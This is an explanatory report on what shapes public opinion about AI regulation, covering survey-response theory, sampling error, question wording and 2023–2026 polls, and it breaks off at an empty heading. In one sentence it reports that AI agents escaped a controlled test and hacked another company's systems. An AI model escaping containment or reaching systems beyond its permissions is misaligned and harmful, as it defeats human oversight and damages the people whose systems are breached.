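# Public attitudes toward AI regulation and model behaviour: what shapes them and how stable they are

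## How people arrive at an answer to a survey question about AI

Most of what we know about public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) comes from surveys that universities, polling firms, governments and companies run, mostly online. Many of the questions are about regulation, such as whether governments should test, slow down or forbid some kinds of AI. Others are about model behaviour, which is what an AI model does by default when someone asks it something, including refusing, hedging, flattering or taking sides. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed this research for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, drawing on a database of 1,872 questions from 218 studies conducted between 2014 and 2023. They found general support for regulation, and low to moderate trust in either companies or governments to do it well.

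Researchers use such questions to learn about people's attitudes, which are lasting tendencies to favour or oppose something. They can't observe attitudes directly, so they infer them from answers, usually assuming that the attitudes existed before the interview and that the answers reflect them. There are good reasons to doubt this assumption, and most of them long predate polling on AI.

### Four steps

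Suppose a pollster asks people whether they favour or oppose "a six-month pause in the development of advanced AI" (an invented question). *Background Papers*, by Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues, divides the respondent's work into four steps: understanding the question, recalling whatever is relevant, forming a judgement and selecting a response.

First the respondent has to work out what the question means. The wording of a question about pausing advanced AI may leave open whether "advanced AI" includes the chatbot on her phone, whether that chatbot would stop working, and whether the pause would bind Chinese companies or only American ones. She will settle all this in a second or two, probably without noticing. Even everyday terms can be ambiguous. Tourangeau and colleagues cite research which found that "energy crisis" had a wide range of meanings, and that different kinds of people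 favoured different ones.

Then the respondent searches her memory and recalls only a fraction of what she has heard about AI. She may remember an article about layoffs, a film, or the letter a chatbot helped her write last week. People easily forget persuasive arguments but remain influenced by them, so she may be sure she once heard something convincing about AI without being able to say what it was.

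The third step, judgement, can happen in two ways. Some people already have an opinion and only need to recall it. Tourangeau and colleagues give the example of a Marxist who is asked about bankers and already has a view of bankers as a group. A committed opponent of AI presumably answers the pause question in the same way. Everyone else has to form an opinion from the considerations that came to mind.

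Last, the respondent has to fit her judgement to the options, which might range from "strongly favour" to "strongly oppose". People often take the first option that seems good enough. Some produce an opinion because they would be slightly embarrassed to admit they have none, and some tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. The steps don't always happen in this order, since a respondent may pick an answer before the interviewer has finished reading the question.

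### Answers from people who had no view

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse challenged the usual assumption that people answer survey questions by reporting opinions they already hold. He used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions several times over four years, at intervals of about two years. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered at random.

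Converse's explanation was that some people hold firm opinions, while others give what Converse called nonattitudes, which are answers made up on the spot by people who had no view before they were asked. If six in twenty people hold firm views and the other fourteen answer at random, about seven of the fourteen will give the same answer twice. Thirteen in twenty will then appear consistent, more than half of them by chance.

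Converse's two-group model fitted almost perfectly on only one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power. Converse had picked this question because it was abstract and remote from daily life, and estimated that fewer than one American in five had a real opinion on it. The model fitted the other questions somewhat less well, so some people may really have changed their minds on those.

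Other scholars rejected this diagnosis, arguing that nearly everyone has a stable "true attitude" and that answers change because of measurement error, caused by the difficulty of matching an attitude to the vague language of a survey question. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, found neither side convincing. They accepted that answers are unstable. In a 1980 panel, only 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer to two policy questions when asked again six months later, and about 30% would have done so by chance. But "error" typically makes up half or more of the variation in answers, and proponents of the measurement-error view had never explained what it consisted of.

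### Yes on Monday, no on Friday

Zaller and Feldman define a consideration as any reason a person has for taking one side of an issue rather than the other. Their theory assumes that most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues, and that they answer a survey question by averaging only those that come to mind at that moment. It also assumes that chance partly determines which ones come to mind, and that people are more likely to recall those they have thought about recently.

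In May 1987, one of their respondents, a teacher, emphatically wanted more government spending because the schools were in crisis. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and didn't mention schools. On this theory, the teacher was neither guessing nor lying, and could have held the same beliefs both times.

The same thing can happen with the AI pause. A woman might hold ten equally weighted considerations about it, six in favour and four against. On Monday three of them come to mind: her son's job worries her, she distrusts technology companies, and she would like her mother to get better medical care sooner. Two of the three favour a pause, so she says yes. By Friday she has read about an AI-designed drug and about China's progress. She now thinks of those two reasons against a pause and only her son's job in favour, so she says no. She answers honestly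 both times, and her ten considerations have not changed.

If the three thoughts come up at random, she says yes two times out of three. The chance that she gives the same answer on both days is (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3), or about 56%. These figures change with the number of thoughts she recalls.

| Considerations in mind, out of ten | Chance of saying yes | Chance of the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
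| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 3 | 67% | 56% |
| 5 | 74% | 61% |
| 7 | 83% | 72% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% |

So the theory predicts that people who think about an issue a lot will answer more consistently, and Zaller and Feldman cite later studies that found this for politically well-informed people. It also explains how a poll result can stay the same while many respondents change their answers. If a thousand people had the same three thoughts as this woman, about 67% would express support on Monday and about 67% on Friday, but some 440 of them would have given different answers on the two days.

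To test the theory, Zaller and Feldman used a survey of 457 Americans in May 1987, 360 of whom were interviewed again in June. People answered three policy questions and said what was going through their minds. When interviewers made people stop and think before answering, about three-quarters showed some sign of being torn. Others explained themselves just after answering. In that group, on a question about government job guarantees, people whose remarks all favoured one side repeated their answer in June 91% of the time, compared with 50% for people whose remarks split evenly. The 50% figure is based on only seven people, and the pattern was weaker among those who had to think first. Zaller and Feldman attribute the weaker pattern to errors in classifying the remarks. Another possibility is that people who have just given an answer mention mostly the thoughts that defend it.

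Conflict between the two interviews predicted whether a person would switch answers, while conflict within a single interview hardly did. Like the teacher, many people seem not to notice that they are torn, so asking them how sure they are may not help much.

In a later reconsideration of the book that grew out of this work, Zaller accepted that the model overlooks some attitudes that are harder to shape. People who have already formed an opinion about AI are probably a minority. Dreksler and colleagues quote a 2023 British survey in which 28% saw more risks than benefits in AI, 14% saw more benefits than risks, and 43% saw the two as equal. Some of that 43% must have had considerations on both sides. Others may have had no view and chosen the middle option because it was comfortable, and the percentages alone don't distinguish the two groups.

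### Framing

If answers depend on what comes to mind, then the pollster's wording matters. Researchers distinguish two kinds of framing. Equivalency framing describes the same facts in different but logically equivalent words, such as "experts see a 5% chance that this system causes a disaster" and "experts see a 95% chance that it does not". Emphasis framing stresses one aspect of an issue over others, for example by introducing a pause in AI development as a way to protect jobs or as a way to prevent human extinction.

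Someone who supports the pause under the 5% wording and opposes it under the 95% wording has been inconsistent, because both wordings give the same facts. But someone who supports it only after hearing about jobs may have been reminded of something she cares about.

Earlier questions can also affect what people have in mind when they answer. Zaller and Feldman describe a Cold War experiment in which 37% of Americans said the United States should let in communist reporters. The figure was 73% when people were first asked whether Russia should let in American reporters. In other research they cite, question order shifted answers by an average of 19 percentage points among people who had mixed feelings about an issue and thought it important, but had no effect on other people's answers.

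### Who answers, and how precise the result is

Pollsters can find respondents by drawing a probability sample, which is chosen at random from the whole population. In the United States, this now usually means inviting people at random addresses or telephone numbers to join a panel that takes surveys online. An opt-in sample consists of volunteers who come through advertisements or websites that offer rewards, or who sign up on their own.

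The best comparison of probability-based panels and opt-in samples is Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*. In the summer of 2021, Pew gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 American adults across three panels and three opt-in samples, and checked the results against 28 known figures, mostly from government data. The probability-based panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. For adults under 30, the opt-in error was 11.2 points. Much of the opt-in error seems to come from people who click "yes" to everything. In the opt-in samples, 8% of respondents said yes to at least ten of sixteen unrelated questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the panels. Such respondents could inflate support in a poll that asks whether people support a list of AI rules.

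All three probability-based panels, which recruit at random, overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, because politically engaged people are more likely to join. The comparison also covered only facts such as voting and employment. Nobody can check an attitude poll in this way, because there is no official record of how many Americans want an AI pause.

Pollsters usually report a margin of error, which *How precise are polls really?* (Kennedy and Atske, 2026) describes as "wiggle room", the range within which the true answer likely falls. For a simple random sample of 1,000 people who split evenly, the standard formula gives 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 3 percentage points either way. About 95 in 100 such samples would give a result within 3 points of the figure for the whole population.

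An opt-in sample is not drawn at random, so its margin of error has to rest on modelling assumptions, according to Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*. Some opt-in polls instead report a "credibility interval", which looks just like a margin of error. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) cautions in its guide *Margin of Sampling Error* (2023) that this interval depends on assumptions that may be hard to validate. Even for good polls, the reported margin is usually too small, according to AAPOR's *Building trust through more realistic expectations*. It accounts for chance in who is sampled but not for the distortion from a loaded question, which would remain even if a pollster asked ten million people and the margin became tiny.

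These cautions apply to much of the older research on AI. Of 112 studies in the database that Dreksler and colleagues used, 18% used probability samples, and 43% recruited people online without quotas or adjustments to make the sample resemble the population.

### Why AI is a hard case

AI as a survey topic adds difficulties of its own, starting with what the term means. Surveys have used "AI" for self-driving cars, chatbots, facial recognition, medical software and algorithms in general, and experts disagree about what counts. Some surveys ask about "robots" or "automation" instead. It is not clear how much the label matters. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) warns that simple differences in terminology can produce vastly different responses. But Dreksler and colleagues also cite a 2018 survey that asked Americans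 which applications use "AI", "robots" or both, and the choice of term made little difference. Both could be true, because people may have one vague idea of which machines are involved and still feel differently about a robot and an algorithm.

The technology also changes between surveys. A person who answered a question about "AI" in 2019 and answers it again after a year of using chatbots is thinking of something different. If her answer differs, she may have changed her mind, AI may have changed, or different considerations may have come to mind that day. Two interviews are not enough to separate real change from noise, and the statistical test for this needs at least three. Few surveys of AI opinion were designed to track even the public as a whole over time, let alone the same individuals. As of early 2025, Dreksler and colleagues knew of no long-running tracker in the United States.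 The most detailed tracker anywhere was German and surveyed about a thousand people a month between 2020 and 2024.

Someone can use a chatbot every day without having heard of a licence for training large models or a compulsory outside audit. It is hard to say how many people have heard of such proposals, because in many surveys researchers assume that respondents are familiar with AI and don't check. Most people probably first hear of them in the interview, but they can draw on their opinions of companies and governments. In July 2023, 82% of American voters agreed that technology executives cannot be trusted to regulate their own industry. Two months earlier, 68% of British adults had little or no confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Someone who holds both views may answer a question about a new AI regulator differently depending on whether the wording brings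 to mind companies or the government.

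## Public support for restrictions on AI and how it has moved

In the autumn of 2026, most Americans, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans, told pollsters that AI was developing too fast and that the government should regulate it more. Such majorities already existed in 2023, and on several questions the totals have hardly changed since. But opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, grew quickly in 2026, as did the share of people who wanted the president and Congress to make AI a priority.

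### More regulation, but of what kind?

The broadest survey questions are only about whether there should be more regulation. In a University of Southern California (USC) survey of 2,980 Americans in October 2026, 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*). Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October, 80% of Democratic voters and 61% of Republican voters supported stricter government regulation, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.

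The share of people who say the government has done too little to regulate AI depends partly on the answer options. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether the government "is doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not", and 74% said it wasn't. In June and July, 1,320 adults on a probability-based panel answered a question with a middle option, reported in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Of these, 68% said the government had done too little, 22% about the right amount and 8% too much.

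These questions don't specify what the new rules would be, so a respondent who wants "more regulation" might be thinking of fake videos, layoffs or electricity bills.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The poll used a probability-based panel and ran from 24 to 28 September 2026. In it, 64% of adults said AI in the United States was developing too quickly. Another 27% called the pace about right and 8% called it too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

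Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 63% of 5,119 adults said AI was advancing too quickly, close to the 64% in the AP-NORC poll seven months later. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did, according to its *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Hardly anyone was unsure in the AP-NORC poll, but more people chose "about right" or "too slow" than in Pew's. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people without a view don't seem to have inflated AP-NORC's 64%.

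Fewer people say they want a slowdown. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55% said slowing down AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing. The rest were unsure or didn't answer, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent disaster*. A CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults that same week found very few who wanted to stop AI completely. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most thought the United States needed AI to compete and had to develop it faster than China. More people wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it, but many of them evidently wanted both to slow down and to stay ahead of China.

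The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause on advanced AI, reported in October 2025 that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe. Requiring companies to test each model before release would be a much milder measure and would presumably win at least as much support, although people who first hear of the two proposals in an interview may not rank them by strictness as a lawyer would.

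Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 56% of 1,001 voters supported a federal agency for AI and 14% did not, in a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. In October 2026, Navigator asked people to pick the three bodies they would trust most to regulate AI, and none was chosen by a majority. Independent experts came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration with 33%, while AI companies and an international organisation each got 21%. Some of the two-thirds who didn't pick the agency may still support having one but trust three other bodies more.

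A Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 produced a different ranking of who should oversee AI. The technology industry came first with 28%, ahead of state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%). The answers Fox reported did not include independent experts or a new agency, so people who wanted someone other than politicians to oversee AI had little choice but the industry.

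State laws have become a separate dispute because Republicans in Congress have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In Annenberg's survey of February and March 2026, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% preferred the states, and 33% were not sure. Only 1% were unsure whether the government had done too little, so many people who want regulation seem to have no view on who should lead it. The campaign group Demand Progress polled 2,257 likely voters in late 2025 and found that 56% of Democrats and 62% of independents wanted Democratic leaders to fight the attempt to block state laws, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*. The two results are compatible, because a person can want the federal government to lead and also want states to be free to act while it does nothing.

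Disclosure rules are the least controversial restrictions. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), 76% of respondents said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or job applicants. Nearly identical shares wanted companies to disclose AI decisions about customers, and schools to disclose AI evaluations of students. Fewer than 6% disagreed with any of the three. These questions were about decisions about people, so the results may not apply to labels on AI-made pictures or text.

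### Which answers have moved

Two polls will usually differ a little even if nobody has changed their mind. The margin of error for the difference combines the margins of both polls. For two random samples of 1,000 people, each with a margin of about 3.1 points, it is √(3.1² + 3.1²), or about 4.4 points. A rise of two or three points between polls of this size is therefore weak evidence that opinion has changed.

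The best-known American trend comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) shows that nearly all of the rise happened between December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, when the figure was 38%, and August 2023, when it was 52%. Since then it has been 51%, 50% and 52%. Pew changed the wording after 2021, when the question had included a short definition of AI, but the old and new versions gave almost the same result, so the change can't explain the jump.

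The overall share has been flat since 2023, but age groups have moved in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%. These figures are less precise than the overall figure because each age group is much smaller than the full sample, but changes of 12 or 13 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

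Comparing only two dates can also hide a rise followed by a fall. Pollsters for the Napolitan News Service (2026) asked registered voters whether AI programs like ChatGPT were good or bad for America. In June 2023, 35% said good and 34% said bad. By July 2025 the split was 48% good to 28% bad, and in March 2026 it was 39% each. Gallup (2026) also reports that attitudes improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults.

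The most detailed record of this shift comes from a small project by one sociologist, described in *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026). Since 18 April 2024, an automated survey has recruited 11 Americans a day from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Respondents rate their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence", on a scale that Jones converts to run from −3 to +3. Average support fell from 0.99 over the first 30 days to 0.46 over the 30 days to the end of May 2026. Daily averages from 11 people are very noisy, but 8,551 responses over two years are enough to estimate a trend.

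Jones then fitted two straight lines to the series, joined at the date that best fit the data. That date was 18 April 2025, give or take a few weeks. Support rose by about 0.4 points a year before then and fell by about 1 point a year afterwards. Jones calls this analysis speculative, and two straight lines are a crude description of public opinion. The average also remained on the supportive side of zero, and Jones concludes that the data contradict accounts of extreme change.

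Answers to Pew's question showed almost none of this rise and fall. One reason may be that over a third of people choose the middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", and they can become somewhat more or less favourable without changing it. Another may be that people can be concerned about AI without opposing its development.

Answers to other questions have shifted by very different amounts. The figure for harm in daily life comes from a Quinnipiac poll reported in Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

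| What people said | Source | Earlier | Later | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could get out of control and put humankind at risk | CNA | about 62% (Aug 2025) | 62% (Oct 2026) | about 0 |
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew Research Center | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) | +2 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 65% (Feb–Mar 2026) | 68% (June–July 2026) | +3 |
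| The government is not doing enough to regulate AI | Quinnipiac University | 69% (Apr 2025) | 74% (Mar 2026) | +5 |
| There should be more regulation of AI | Navigator Research | 60% (Dec 2025) | 66% (Oct 2026) | +6 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | Pew Research Center | 64% (Aug 2024) | 71% (June 2026) | +7 |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | Bloomberg Law | 44% (Apr 2025) | 55% (Mar 2026) | +11 |
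| I oppose new data centres in my area | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 49% (Feb–Mar 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) | +12 |
| AI is among the top five issues for the president and Congress | Navigator Research | 7% (Dec 2025) | 21% (Oct 2026) | +14 |

The fear of losing control of AI is the steadiest of these, and it may go back further. In a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Americans said AI could threaten civilisation (Reuters, *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say*, 2023). The question was worded differently and the poll covered all adults instead of registered voters, so the closeness to 62% may be partly luck.

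Demand for regulation probably grew, but modestly. It rose six points in Navigator's polling, five in Quinnipiac's and three in Annenberg's, although Annenberg's change is well within the range of chance (95% confidence interval −2 to +7). Demand also had limited room to grow, since 72% of respondents in the 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute already wanted to slow AI development down and only 8% wanted to speed it up.

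Annenberg's two surveys are especially useful because 1,241 people took part in both. In four months, opposition to data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%, and strong opposition from 31% to 44%. Among Republicans, total opposition rose from 39% to 54%. But the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country barely changed, going from 42% to 39%. If people opposed data centres mainly because they disliked AI, the two figures should have risen together, so the cause was probably something more local.

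### Did the news of 2026 leave a mark?

There was plenty of alarming news about AI. Over the summer, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September, a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic because he feared that AI might wipe out humanity. A colleague who remained there estimated the chance of that at more than 10% within a decade. In that month's Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown.

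These events barely show in the overall figures. The share who thought AI was developing too quickly was 63% in February and 64% in late September, though the figures come from different pollsters. The share of voters who feared for humankind was about the same in October as a year earlier. In the Reuters/Ipsos polls, 39% of adults said in September that AI was having a negative impact on society, compared with 36% in August. The September figure was the highest since the question was first asked in March, but the three-point rise could easily be sampling error.

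In October, USC found that 76% said the government was doing too little, eight points more than Annenberg had found in June and July. But Quinnipiac had already found 74% in March with a different question. The USC result may reflect a real rise or only a difference between panels, and telling the two apart would require asking similar people the same question again.

People did increasingly want the government to deal with AI. In Navigator's polls, the share who placed it among their top five issues rose from 11% in August to 16% in September and 21% in early October. The news may explain the rise, but so may the midterm election campaign, in which AI and data centres featured heavily. Most people who heard in September that AI might be dangerous had probably thought so already, and the news may have made the issue a higher priority for them without changing their opinion of it.

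### Choosing between two proposals

Most polls let people support every goal without choosing among them. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Most also said this about limiting environmental harm and growing the economy, as did about half about promoting innovation. Some of these goals would conflict if a government pursued them all.

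Pollsters can use a forced choice between two positions to reveal people's priorities. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. But a single question covers only one trade-off, and "safely and responsibly" is hard to oppose.

A conjoint experiment can examine several conflicts at once. Researchers ask people to choose between proposals with randomly set features, then use many such choices to estimate how much each feature matters. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

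Each participant first read a short text about the benefits and risks of AI in one area (the workplace, policing or warfare), then saw two proposals for regulating AI in that area side by side. Each proposal had three features, each with two possible values.

- The purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
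- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

The participant saw three pairs of proposals in each of three areas, chose one proposal from each pair, and rated both from 1 to 7.

A person who chose a national safety proposal from technology firms over an international innovation proposal from governments may have wanted safety, trusted firms or disliked international rules, and that choice alone can't show which. But across all 256,302 proposals that people evaluated, the safety proposals had nearly the same mix of authors and levels (such as national or international) as the innovation proposals. If people chose the safety proposals more often, the purpose must be the reason.

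The calculation is simple. For each feature, Lundgren and Tallberg take all the proposals that had it and work out what share of them people chose, with some weighting to make the samples resemble each country's population. They call this share the marginal mean:

marginal mean of safety = safety proposals chosen ÷ safety proposals shown

People always chose one of two proposals, so a feature that made no difference would score 50%. Safety scored about 12 points higher than innovation, roughly 56% to 44%. Governments scored about 3 points higher than firms, and international rules about 3 points higher than national ones.

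The 12-point gap understates how often respondents chose safety proposals over innovation proposals when the two were paired. Each pair contained two different proposals from a set of eight, four for each purpose. About 43% of pairs (three in seven) therefore had two proposals with the same purpose, and in those pairs safety proposals scored 50% by default. To reach 56% overall, safety proposals must have won about 60% of their pairings with innovation proposals, because 0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × 60% is about 56%.

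Three in five is a clear preference, but much narrower than the 73% to 23% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. This is partly because the experiment covered countries where people care less about safety than Americans do. It also gave people other features to weigh, and described innovation in more neutral terms than a race against the rest of the world.

Some participants chose carelessly. About 39% failed a demanding attention check, though excluding them left the results much the same. Participants also chose the first-listed proposal 55.8% of the time, so being listed first helped a proposal about as much as having a safety purpose did. This doesn't bias the results, because safety proposals came first as often as innovation proposals.

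The preference for having government write the rules was 4 points stronger in the second area people considered than in the first, and 3 points stronger in the third than in the first. Since it averaged only about 3 points across all three areas, people seem to have started with almost no preference about who should write the rules. Some may have formed one while answering, much as Zaller and Feldman's theory of survey answers would predict. The preference for safety, however, was about as strong at the start as at the end.

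Countries agreed on safety much more than on the other two features.

| Country | Purpose | Who develops the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | safety | firms, slightly | international |
| China | leans to safety, but could be chance | government | national |
| Germany | safety | government | international |
| India | safety, modestly | no clear preference | international |
| South Africa | safety | no clear preference | international |
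| United Kingdom | safety | government | international |
| United States | safety | government | no clear preference |

The American result on international rules agrees with an ordinary poll from May 2026, in which 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently (Fox News, 2026). The even split reflected party disagreement rather than indifference, since 6 in 10 Democrats favoured coordination and 6 in 10 Republicans favoured independence.

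Trust in government explains only some of the pattern in the third column. In a 2023 KPMG study cited by Axios, 86% of people in China were confident in their government's ability to regulate AI, which fits their preference for government rules. In India, 70% were confident, but the experiment found no clear preference there. Only 49% were confident in the United States, yet people still preferred government to firms, perhaps because they trust AI companies even less.

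Even the less popular features received average ratings above the midpoint of the scale, which suggests that most people would accept many kinds of regulation. Before the experiment, participants also rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" from 1 to 7. The average was 5.6 in China, 5.5 in the United Kingdom, 5.4 in the United States and 4.8 in India. Acquiescence bias may have raised all four averages, since agreeing with the statement meant supporting regulation.

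Public support for restrictions on AI may extend only to high-risk systems. *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025), from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, reports on an April 2025 survey of 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States. In all six countries, people generally wanted the government to decide when AI is safe and didn't want technology companies to develop it without restrictions, but they thought regulation should cover only high-risk systems. When they chose three things that AI regulation should protect, human rights came first in every country. Innovation still mattered to many people, most of all in Japan, South Africa and the United States. AlgoSoc also notes that many participants were ambivalent about how to regulate AI.

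### Priorities and votes

People can want more regulation without voting for it. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers. Fewer said the same of competition from foreign workers (74%), large corporations (73%) or illegal immigration (60%). Yet when Navigator asked people that month to choose the five issues the president and Congress should focus on, only 21% included AI. Inflation and the cost of living got 61%, jobs and the economy 44%, and healthcare 41%. AI was about level with crime and taxes.

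The 21% may overstate how much AI matters to people, because respondents had five picks and few of those who chose AI may have ranked it first. It also misses some concern about AI, since someone who fears losing her job to it may well have picked "jobs and the economy" instead.

Even voters who care most about AI would find it hard to know whom to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Earlier in the year, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reported on a question asking whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Donald Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 24% said "about the same", a larger share than in any of the other seven areas.

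Some voters had a more direct choice on data centres, which polls had already shown to be unpopular. Reuters (2026) reported that in June 2026 only 33% of 4,531 adults agreed that building data centres rapidly was mainly a good thing, and most would oppose one in their own community. By October, about two-thirds opposed new data centres anywhere in the country, and even more opposed them locally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

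On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against data centres in nearly all of them, Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

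These votes are better evidence of commitment than any poll, because the voters will live with the result, including any jobs or tax revenue they turn down. They are weaker evidence about AI, because Capital B reports that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, which would be reasons to object to a large data centre whatever it was used for. Navigator's *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) had found something similar in December 2025, when the most popular approach to new data centres was to protect consumers from high costs and environmental damage. In Annenberg's summer survey, people who used AI many times a month or almost every day opposed data centres in their area by 60% to 17%, nearly as strongly as people who never used it.

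The places that voted on the 41 measures were also not a random sample. A town is more likely to hold such a vote if a developer wants to build there and enough residents already object. Voters elsewhere might have been less hostile or not cared enough to turn out. A restriction also applies only within the town or county that passes it, so a resident who wants AI development to continue can vote for it and expect the company to build somewhere else.

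## How the wording of a question changes the result

When Americans voted on data centres in November 2026, they could only accept or reject a restriction. Polls can offer other choices, which may change support for the restriction considerably. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Given a choice between no new data centres in their community and data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was data centres with safeguards, support for the ban fell to 38%.

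The AI Policy Institute wrote the questions and ran the survey for *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) itself, using volunteers from the online marketplace Cint Exchange. According to the report, the institute isn't a neutral party because it is a think tank that favours caution, and it has a sister organisation that does advocacy.

### The alternative on offer

AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of the six questions, three about AI models and three about data centres. Each question offered voters two of the same three policies: no AI-specific rules, safeguards or a ban. Voters who chose neither were unsure.

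| Choice offered | AI models | Data centres nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards or no rules | 78% to 8% | 73% to 6% |
| Safeguards or a ban | 66% to 21% | 47% to 38% |
| A ban or no rules | 63% to 17% | 57% to 21% |

Voters can change sides between these questions without contradicting themselves. A voter who likes data centres with safeguards best, a ban second, and data centres without AI rules least would choose the ban over data centres without rules but reject it when the alternative is data centres with safeguards. The results suggest that about 38% of voters preferred a ban to safeguards and that a ban was the second choice of roughly another 19%.

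People who are asked only whether they oppose a local data centre have to imagine the alternative. The 61% who opposed one in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey were probably picturing a data centre under present rules, which would explain why the figure is close to the 57%.

The safeguards on offer were also unusually attractive. They could include safety requirements, transparency rules and retraining for workers, and the question gave no cost for them. It didn't mention electricity bills or water, so some of the 47% might still vote against a real data centre. The questions about AI models had the same weakness. They offered safeguards that would stop AI from helping to make bioweapons and from escaping human control, again with no stated cost. Respondents chose safeguards over no regulation by 78% to 8% without reading any objection to safeguards, although the AI Policy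 Institute describes its forced choices as setting each option against its strongest objection.

The institute also compared eight questions about federal oversight of advanced AI. Support ranged from 59% to 78%, and opposition never exceeded 24%. The questions describe different policies, so wording doesn't explain the whole 19-point range. Two of them are about testing models before release. 71% of voters supported a bill requiring companies to run safety tests, while 59% supported testing by government experts for national-security risks. Voters may have cared about who does the testing, or they may have been persuaded by the argument that the bill would stop adversaries from exploiting unsafe American technology, which was made only for the bill.

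Offering a middle option can matter even more. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) lists two polls from that year about the speed of AI development. In the poll for the AI Policy Institute, 72% wanted to slow AI down rather than develop it more quickly. The polling company Public First also let people choose to continue at around the same pace; 39% chose that option and only 33% wanted to slow down. The samples and exact wording differed too, but the 39-point gap in support for slowing down is hard to explain without the extra option.

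### Supporting a ban and preferring standards

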